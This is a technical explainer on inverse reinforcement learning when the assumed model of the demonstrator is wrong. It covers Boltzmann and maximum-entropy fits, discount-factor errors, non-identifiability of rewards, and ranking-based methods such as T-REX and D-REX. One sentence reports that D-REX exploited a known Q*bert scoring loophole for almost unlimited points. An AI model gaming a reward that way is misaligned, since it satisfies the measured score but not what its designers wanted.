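In the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing action x from a menu is proportional to e^(βr(x)), where β > 0 sets how strongly the demonstrator responds to reward. If a is worth 1 more than b and β is 1, the demonstrator picks a over b 73 per cent of the time. If β is 5, this rises to 99.3 per cent.

In a task with many steps, r(x) becomes the value of taking an action and then acting optimally. The maximum causal entropy model, usually shortened to maximum entropy, instead uses the policy that maximises expected discounted reward plus α times the randomness of its choices (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The probabilities are again exponential, with 1/α in place of β, but an action's value includes a bonus for later randomness.

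The Boltzmann and maximum entropy models are identical for a single choice, but they can differ when one choice leads to another. Suppose action A leads to a state with a single option worth 1, and action B leads to a state with ten options worth 0.9 each. Ignoring discounting, a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10 picks B 27 per cent of the time. Under maximum entropy with α = 0.1, the value of B rises to 0.9 + 0.1 ln 10, or 1.13, and the demonstrator picks B 79 per cent of the time. Skalse and Abate defend this behaviour with the example of a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections. Someone who expects to make mistakes has reason to choose the route on which mistakes do less harm.

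### What maximum likelihood converges to

If q(x_t) is the probability that the Boltzmann model gives to the observed choice, maximum likelihood minimises the average of

−ln q(x_t) = ln(Σ e^(βr(x))) − βr(x_t)

where the sum runs over the menu. For a menu of n actions, the logarithm of the sum lies between β times the highest reward and that amount plus ln n. Dividing the whole expression by β therefore gives the suboptimality loss plus at most ln(n)/β. So maximum likelihood minimises a smoothed version of the suboptimality loss, and for linear rewards it is still a convex problem.

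Now suppose the demonstrator's choices are independent draws from a distribution p that no reward in the class reproduces. As data accumulate, the average converges to

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, which is zero if p = q and positive otherwise. Maximum likelihood therefore converges to the reward whose predicted behaviour has the lowest KL divergence from the demonstrator's behaviour. With several menus, it minimises the average divergence.

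This guarantee is agnostic, since it needs no assumption about how the demonstrator chooses. It also limits prediction errors: if the divergence on a menu is 0.02, Pinsker's inequality implies that the model's probability for any action is wrong by at most 0.1. But the formula does not include the true reward. Only the assumed model connects behaviour to reward, so if that model is wrong, accurate predictions do not imply an accurate reward.

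Maximum likelihood failed earlier for perfect demonstrators because a small reward class doesn't describe how they choose among correct answers. This section covers imperfect demonstrators, whose mistakes the noise model describes wrongly.

### A bias that looks like a preference

Suppose action a has a true reward of 1 and action b has a true reward of 0. One demonstrator picks a 60 per cent of the time. The Boltzmann model reproduces this if e^(β × advantage of a) equals 0.6/0.4, so the fitted advantage of a over b is ln(1.5)/β, or about 0.41/β. The size of this advantage may be wrong, but the fitted reward correctly ranks a above b. A learner that acts on it always takes a and earns 1, while the demonstrator earns 0.6 on average.

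Another demonstrator has a systematic bias, perhaps because b always comes first on the list, and picks b 60 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives b an advantage of ln(1.5)/β. The learner then always takes b and earns nothing, while the demonstrator earns 0.4 on average.

More data make the learner more confident without correcting the error. With β = 1, the standard error of the fitted advantage falls from about 0.20 after 100 choices to 0.02 after 10,000, but the estimate still converges to 0.41 in favour of b. Measures of fit don't reveal the error either, because the fitted model reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, so the KL divergence is zero.

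Changing β to another positive number doesn't help, since it only rescales the advantage. A negative β, which describes a demonstrator who tends to pick the worse action, would explain the data equally well if a ranked above b. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner with a preference for simple explanations always faces such degenerate solutions when it infers the reward and the behavioural model together from one data set.

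### Which wrong models still give the right order?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors each standard model tolerates. They define a behavioural model as any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The demonstrator follows one model, while the learner assumes another and finds a reward that would produce the observed policy under the assumed model. The learner has unlimited data, and the assumed model must be able to reproduce any policy the demonstrator follows.

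| Assumed model | Learned reward has the right optimal policies if and only if | Learned reward ranks all policies correctly if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | The demonstrator takes every action sometimes, and the optimal ones most often | The demonstrator is Boltzmann, with any β |
| Maximum entropy | No simple condition known | The demonstrator follows the same model, with any α |
| Always optimal | The model is exactly right, and the demonstrator reveals every optimal action | Never guaranteed, even if the model is right |

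The two demonstrators above fall on opposite sides of the Boltzmann condition in the middle column.

A Boltzmann fit can identify the best action and still rank the others wrongly. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the demonstrator picks them 50, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. The fit puts the best action first but the worst one second. If the best action later becomes unavailable, the learner will take the worst.

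It also matters that the model can reproduce the behaviour, because with a small reward class it often can't. The demonstrator from earlier faces {(1,0), (0,1)} and {(20,0), (0,10)} equally often and takes the wrong action one time in ten on each menu, so the right action is always the most likely one. But if the class contains only the rewards w·x1 + (1−w)·x2 and β is 1, maximum likelihood gives w ≈ 0.42, which gets the low-stakes menu wrong. Under the Boltzmann model, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, but this demonstrator makes them equally often on both menus.

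If the weights can take any value, an exact fit is possible, with about −1.98 on the first attribute and −4.17 on the second. These weights rank the options in both menus correctly, as the theorem guarantees. But both are negative, so a learner using them prefers less of each attribute and chooses (0,0) over (1,0). The theorem doesn't rule this out because it only covers the menus that generated the data.

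### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate also prove that no standard model guarantees the right optimal policies if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that even the smallest error in the discount factor can be serious, although Skalse and Abate had expected a small error to do little harm.

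They explain this with a three-state task. The rewards and discount factors below are added for illustration. A traveller can go straight to a destination or make a detour through another town. The direct road gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The traveller uses a discount factor of 0.95, but the learner assumes 0.94.

Another candidate reward also gives 1 for the direct road, but −188 for the first leg of the detour and 200 for the second. At a discount factor of 0.94, the detour is worth −188 + 0.94 × 200 = 0, as it is under the true reward. The two rewards therefore predict the same behaviour, so the learner might return either. At 0.95, however, the detour is worth −188 + 190 = 2, which is more than the direct road. A learner that returns this reward and then plans with the correct discount factor takes the detour and earns nothing under the true reward.

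If the learner's guess were 0.949, the same thing would happen with −1,898 and 2,000. Moving reward between earlier and later steps so that it cancels at one particular discount factor is called potential shaping.

Limiting the size of rewards reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. If no reward can exceed 1, shaping can change the detour's value by at most 0.01 in this example, but that is enough to reverse a choice between options whose values differ by only 0.005. A narrower class of rewards can solve the problem completely. For example, Skalse and Abate point out that if only one transition has a nonzero reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

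Wrong beliefs about the environment cause similar problems. In another of their examples, an agent on a slippery grid tries to move right and goes straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each move averages 1, as does a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. On a grid that isn't slippery, the agent always goes straight, so the first reward encourages moving right and the second discourages it.

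Skalse and Abate measure such errors with the STARC distance. They remove the parts of each reward that don't affect how policies compare, rescale what remains to length one, and take half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, and a constant reward is 0.5 away from any reward that favours some policies over others. The loss from optimising the wrong reward, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance.

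If actions affect where the agent goes, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 when the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong. The same holds for wrong transition probabilities. But a wrong β or α causes no error on this measure.

### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they also start with a negative result. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, and for whom every observed action was the most likely one. Maximum likelihood still estimates the reward parameters with a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

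In an example from Hong and colleagues, a demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers are good if the reward parameter θ is near 1, and low numbers are good if it is near 0. The observer sees one choice, the number 1, and infers that θ is near 1. But θ is near 0, and the demonstrator has a quirk that makes numbers extremely close to 1 a billion times more likely than the model predicts. The range of numbers affected can be so narrow that the demonstrator still hardly ever picks from it, which makes the KL divergence between the model and the demonstrator's actual behaviour tiny. They consider this unlikely in practice because the quirk has to match the observed actions exactly.

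Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity. As θ varies, the log-probability of each action must curve downwards by at least some c > 0. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence at the true θ

where the divergence is between the demonstrator's behaviour and what the assumed model predicts for the true reward.

The last step of the published proof is not justified as written, because it treats choices made under the true reward as if they were made under the learned one. With unlimited data, a simpler argument works and needs log-concavity only for the assumed model. Let L(θ) be the expected value of −ln q. Maximum likelihood minimises L, which has curvature of at least c, so L at the true θ exceeds its minimum by at least c/2 times the squared error. By the earlier formula, this excess is the KL divergence at the true θ minus the KL divergence at the learned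 θ. The second divergence is non-negative, so the excess is at most the first, and multiplying by 2/c gives the bound.

The example with a and b shows how tight the bound can be. Let θ be the advantage of a. Its true value is 1, and the learner considers values between −1 and 1. With β = 1, c is about 0.197.

| How often the demonstrator picks a | KL divergence at the true reward | Bound on squared error | Actual squared error |
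|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.040 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.120 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.240 | 2.44 | 1.98 |

The learner gets the order right if its error is below 1, and the bound guarantees this whenever the divergence is below about 0.098. A small enough bias therefore does not change the order here, and the bias that reversed it has a large divergence.

Strong log-concavity is hard to satisfy. Hong and colleagues give a small grid where moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, and a natural model of behaviour there violates the condition. Taken literally, the condition also fails in any state where all actions are equally good, such as a trap the agent can't leave. The argument above avoids that problem because it only requires the average over states to curve.

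The KL divergence can also be bounded for a demonstrator with the wrong discount factor, but the bound is very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a divergence of 500.

The experiments are more encouraging than this bound. In three 8 × 4 grids, the learner had to infer the reward for reaching a goal from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4. The true value was 3. A closer stopping point gave a reward of 1, and moves went in the wrong direction 30 per cent of the time. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated that risk or discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence.

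Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The learner inferred the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations at a time. To test human biases, they trained a policy to imitate ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The error in the inferred position fell as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards the imitation policy.

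### Where the two analyses agree

Hong and colleagues, like Skalse and Abate, find that a small error in the model of behaviour can lead to a very wrong reward, and neither group offers a guarantee for new environments. Hong and colleagues note that some environments would amplify even a slight error in the reward. In their longer 2024 article, Skalse and Abate add that, when the model is right, the remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless as long as the learner uses the reward in the environment where it was learned.

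The results of Hong and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate differ mainly in how they measure the error in a reward. Suppose option *a* is better than option *b* by 0.004. With β = 1, a Boltzmann demonstrator picks *a* 50.1 per cent of the time. If a slight bias reduces this to 49.9 per cent, the fitted reward puts *b* ahead by 0.004. Hong and colleagues use squared distance, which here is only 0.000064. The STARC distance, which Skalse and Abate use, is 1, the largest possible, because the order is reversed. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model is sensitive to small changes in the policy in this way.

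Which measure is more useful depends on why the choices are so close to even. If the demonstrator follows the model, acting on the wrong order loses only 0.004. But the same data could come from a demonstrator who can barely tell a valuable action from a worthless one, in which case the learner could lose far more.

The other difference is whether the data identify a single reward. In the detour example, two rewards have exactly the same likelihood, so the log-likelihood doesn't curve between them and Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't apply. They exclude such cases by assuming that one reward fits best, but Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases.

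Hong and colleagues also infer only a single number in each experiment, so no two candidate rewards differ only by shaping. Their results are therefore good evidence that better models of people help when the reward class is very small and the data can identify the reward. The experiments don't test the failures that Skalse and Abate describe, which come from much larger classes.

### Outvoted by poor demonstrators

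Pooling data from several demonstrators creates another problem. Kim and colleagues use it to compare likelihood methods with their own feasible reward sets, in an example with two actions, a1 and a2, where the ideal policy always takes a1. One good demonstrator takes a1 almost every time, while several bad ones always take a2. The maximum-entropy estimator assigns each demonstrator a fixed β based on their declared gap, then fits one reward to all the data.

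Suppose there are one good demonstrator and two bad ones, all with β = 1, and the good one chooses a1 99 per cent of the time. Only 33 per cent of the pooled choices are a1, so the fitted reward puts a2 ahead by 0.71, where the largest possible lead is 1. If the good demonstrator's declared gap were 0.01, no reward in the feasible set could put a2 ahead by more than about 0.01.

Giving the bad demonstrators a lower β only raises the number of them needed to cause the problem. With β = 5 for the good demonstrator and 0.1 for the bad ones, 95 bad demonstrators are enough to put a2 ahead by at least 0.5, according to Kim and colleagues' formula.

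The comparison favours the feasible set, however, because the bad demonstrators have a declared gap of 1, the largest possible, and so add no constraint. They would not affect the likelihood fit either if their β were zero. Estimating β from the choices would not give zero, because people who always take a2 look like very consistent experts.

Kim and colleagues give an example in which methods that learn from rankings fail in a similar way. These methods usually assume that the probability of ranking one demonstration above another depends exponentially on the difference in their rewards. The example has three actions, and only a1 has any true reward. One demonstrator always takes a1, two take a2 99 per cent of the time and a1 otherwise, and a fourth always takes a3. The data contain three correct comparisons, each ranking one of the first three demonstrators above the fourth.

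Rewards must be non-negative and sum to one. Moving reward from a1 to a2 makes two of the comparisons more likely and one less likely, so the estimator puts all the reward on a2 and none on a1. All the rankings are correct, but none compares the perfect demonstrator with the two mediocre ones. Adding those two comparisons would move all the reward to a1. The feasible set avoids the error without those comparisons because the observer has declared that the perfect demonstrator's gap is zero, and the ranking method is not given this information.

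## When can a learner do better than its demonstrator?

A learner that sees only its demonstrator's choices cannot be sure of doing better than the demonstrator. In a small version of the all-zeros example from Sakaue and colleagues, the options in every round are −1, 0 and 1, the reward is either the number chosen or its negative, and the demonstrator always chooses 0. Because the demonstrator's choices are the same under both rewards, the learner must also behave the same way under both. If its choices average m per round, its average reward is m in one case and −m in the other. It can match the demonstrator in both cases only if m is 0, which leaves it an average of 1 per round below the optimum.

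This limit would not apply if the learner were also told that larger numbers are better. It would then take 1 and do better than the demonstrator every time. Syed and Schapire's learner used this kind of knowledge to drive better than a demonstrator who was trying to hit cars.

An irrational demonstrator can reveal more about the reward than a rational one. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person near a hole moves away whatever the rewards are, so their choice doesn't show which reward is larger. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns which one it is.

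### Separating the reward from the mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who doesn't know how the demonstrator errs cannot infer both the errors and the reward from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all of the person's biases. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is the observed policy. Every reward is part of some pair that fits, because one possible planner outputs the observed policy whatever the reward. More data would not help, because they already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

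For example, someone who eats cake every evening may like cake and choose well, dislike it and always choose the worst option, or not care and eat it out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the learner does, some reward leaves it with at least half the largest possible regret. If the class contains the negative of every reward, this follows because a policy's regret under R plus its regret under −R always equals the difference between the best and worst values under R, so one of the two is at least half that difference. On the menu {−1, 0, 1} the difference is 2, and half of it is the loss of 1 per round found above.

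A natural response is to prefer the simplest pair that fits, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann give two reasons why this fails. The first is that a few lines of code can turn any policy into a pair that fits but tells us nothing:

- a planner that outputs the policy regardless of the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 otherwise
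- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

Every pair that fits also produces the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. These three are close to that minimum complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair is longer because it must also specify the strength of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate.

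The second reason is that if a planner p and a reward R fit the demonstrations, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before applying p. The two sign reversals cancel, so both pairs produce the same behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer the first reason as a conjecture, and it may be wrong, because a person's wants and biases could be very complicated yet still be the shortest account of the behaviour they produce. The argument may also prove too much, since it would apply to physics as well. A "law of nature" that merely lists every event is never much longer than the shortest program that generates those events, yet physicists still prefer simple laws.

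This objection does not rule out the sign reversal. Suppose the reversed pair takes five more bits to write than the true one, and each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability. The reversed pair is then 32 times less likely, and no observation can change that ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation cannot provide these assumptions. The Boltzmann model includes one, that β is positive.

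It is unclear how many such assumptions a learner needs. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a hopeful case in which a few labelled examples of biases let an algorithm make sense of the psychology literature and work out the rest. In its bleak case, biases and preferences share so many brain mechanisms that the algorithm misclassifies whatever lies beyond its examples, and making it more intelligent doesn't help. Sammy Martin suggests in a comment on the post that the learner could compare what people do with what they approve of, because some biases affect only one of the two. This comparison wouldn't reveal biases that affect both.

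### Ranked demonstrations

A person can supply some of the missing information by ranking demonstrations. If the menu is {−1, 0, 1} and the person ranks 0 above −1, the learner can infer that 1 is best, even though nobody has demonstrated it.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, a method that works this way. A neural network assigns each state a reward, and training adjusts the network until higher-ranked trajectories have higher total rewards. A second program then learns a policy that maximises this reward.

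The demonstrator no longer has to be optimal for any reward in the class, but the reward that fits the rankings must remain correct for behaviour better than anything in the data. This can fail for the cook from the first section, who values one spoonful of salt at 3, none at 2 and two at 1. Suppose the cook demonstrates a dish with no salt and a dish with one spoonful, and correctly ranks the second higher. A reward that is linear in salt and fits this ranking is highest at two spoonfuls, which is worse than both demonstrations.

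In the main tests, the demonstrations came from partly trained game-playing agents and were ranked by their true score. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled its score in four. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but scored 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. Each T-REX score is the best of three training runs.

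Human rankings are less accurate. Paid workers who compared videos of the demonstrations ranked between 63 and 88 per cent of the pairs correctly, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in about 15 per cent of pairs.

### A condition for beating the demonstrator

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a sufficient condition. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. Let η be the largest error in the learned reward at any state. Let F be the largest difference, over all features, between the discounted totals of the learner's policy and the truly optimal policy. The learner beats the demonstrator if

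demonstrator's gap > F + 2η/(1−γ)

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the learner's gap. Under the learned reward, the two policies differ in value by at most F. The second term accounts for errors in the reward, as in Syed and Schapire's bound.

Suppose γ is 0.9, η is 0.01, F is 0.3 and the features lie between 0 and 1, so that no policy can earn more than 10. The learner is then certain to beat any demonstrator who falls more than 0.5 short of the optimum. The condition gives no guarantee for demonstrators within 0.5 of the optimum.

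The learner cannot compute F without knowing the optimal policy. A variant that is not in the paper replaces F with κ, the amount by which the learner's policy falls short of the best policy under the learned reward. The proof is the same, and a learner that optimises the learned reward perfectly has κ = 0. In the example, such a learner beats any demonstrator whose gap exceeds 0.2. But η still depends on the true reward, so the learner cannot check whether the condition holds.

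Brown, Goo and Niekum also estimate how quickly comparisons narrow down the weights. In their formula, each random comparison halves the remaining possible weights, so seven comparisons rule out 99 per cent of them. This estimate is too optimistic when there are few features, because a correct comparison never rules out the true weights. With two features, k random comparisons leave an average of 1/(k+1) of the possible weights, or an eighth after seven comparisons.

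### Rankings without a person

The same paper introduces D-REX, which makes its own rankings. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then replaces a growing share of that policy's actions with random ones. It ranks the resulting trajectories from least to most noisy and passes them to T-REX.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than chance and that more noise makes the behaviour worse. Consider the two demonstrators from the last section, who choose between a good action a and a worthless action b. For the one who picks a 60 per cent of the time, noise makes the policy worse by moving it towards 50 per cent, so D-REX correctly learns to prefer a. The other picks b 60 per cent of the time, so noise improves the policy. Every ranking is then backwards, and D-REX learns to prefer b, as the Boltzmann fit did.

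D-REX also has difficulty with features the demonstrator neglects. If a feature is equally common at every noise level, the method treats it as irrelevant, even if it matters and the demonstrator was no better than chance at achieving it.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, counting the best of three runs. On a simulated running robot, it scored 973 against the best demonstration's 188. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14. In Q*bert, it found a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. This counts as a success because the experiment uses the game score as the true reward, but someone who wanted the learner to play the game properly might disagree.

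Kim and colleagues observe that the theory behind these methods guarantees better performance but not recovery of the reward. They add that ranking methods don't apply when demonstrators are equally good but specialise in different tasks, a case where their own coverage result helps.

Another approach encourages the learner to explore. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) combines imitation with a bonus for visiting situations the learner is uncertain about. It proves a regret guarantee, although the analysis does not directly cover the version used in the experiments. According to the paper, surpassing the demonstrations depends partly on the true reward favouring novelty. That is plausible in a game where progress reveals new screens, but less so in driving, where many of the situations a careful demonstrator never visits are crashes.

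### Demonstrators of unknown skill

Differences between demonstrators can partly replace rankings. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every demonstrator's data mix the same two policies, one optimal and one worse, in unknown proportions that differ between demonstrators. A network learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action. The method uses these predictions and its current estimate of the proportions to work out how likely each action is to be optimal, then updates the proportions and repeats.

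The sign problem reappears here. If one demonstrator acts optimally 90 per cent of the time and another does so 10 per cent of the time, the data fit equally well with the labels "optimal" and "worse" swapped. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert to check a few labels. They used five queries in their main experiments and found that a single query worked about as well.

In one study's hardest test, six demonstrators acted optimally only 5 to 15 per cent of the time. The learner, which could also practise in the environment, scored 5,932 on a simulated four-legged robot. The demonstrations averaged 1,816, and a learner trained only on the optimal ones scored 5,542. Because the data contained optimal actions, the learner mainly had to find them, whereas T-REX tries to do better than the best behaviour it has seen.

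The experiments also satisfy the main assumption by construction, because all the worse actions came from a single partly trained policy. If each demonstrator erred in a different way, the network could recognise them by their habits, which may not reflect their skill. The theorem on recovering the optimal policy also requires that no policy can gain by concentrating on a few high-scoring actions. This is hard to verify because it depends on the optimal policy, which is unknown.

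### A demonstrator who is still learning

People learning a task often improve with practice, so the order of their attempts is a rough ranking. Brown and colleagues tested this with T-REX by ranking a training agent's later attempts above its earlier ones. On most sets of robot demonstrations, the results were comparable to those from true rankings. If a demonstrator got worse as they tired, the method would rank their worse attempts above their better ones.

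Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, prove how much an observer can learn from a demonstrator who is still learning. The demonstrator repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which gives a random reward between 0 and 1, and the observer sees the choices but not the rewards. A demonstrator who already knew the best option would choose it every time and reveal nothing about how bad the others are. While still learning, the demonstrator tries a poor option until the evidence against it is strong enough, and gives up sooner if the option is much worse than the best.

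One of the algorithms they study tries every remaining option once per pass. After n passes, it drops an option whose average payment trails the best by at least

2√(2 ln T/n)

where T is the total number of rounds. The observer can therefore use this expression as an estimate of the option's gap when the demonstrator abandons it. With T = 10,000, an option that lasts 500 passes has an estimated gap of 0.38, and one that lasts 2,000 passes has an estimated gap of 0.19.

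If the demonstrator tries an option n times on average, the observer's error is of order 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor. Someone who saw all the payments could do little better. Guo and colleagues also prove that no estimator can improve on 1/√n by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With two options, a demonstrator who tries the worse one n times on average has a regret of n times the gap between them, so the error is of order √(gap/regret). For a given gap, four times the regret lets the observer halve the error.

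A learner with these estimates can skip the exploration and go straight to the best option. It also knows how much worse the others are, which matters if the options later come with different prices. But it cannot discover an option better than those the demonstrator tried.

Here the observer must know the demonstrator's learning algorithm. If they know its general form but not how cautious it is, they can still estimate the gaps up to a common scale, for example that one option's gap is twice another's. Assuming the wrong algorithm is worse. Suppose the demonstrator tries two options at random for 464 rounds, then commits to whichever gave more reward. An observer who assumes the elimination rule above will estimate a gap of about 0.56, whether the true gap is 0.01 or 0.9, because the timing of the switch was fixed in advance and carries no information about the rewards.

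Guo and colleagues leave open the case of demonstrators who randomise their exploration, as people do, and the extension to tasks with many steps.
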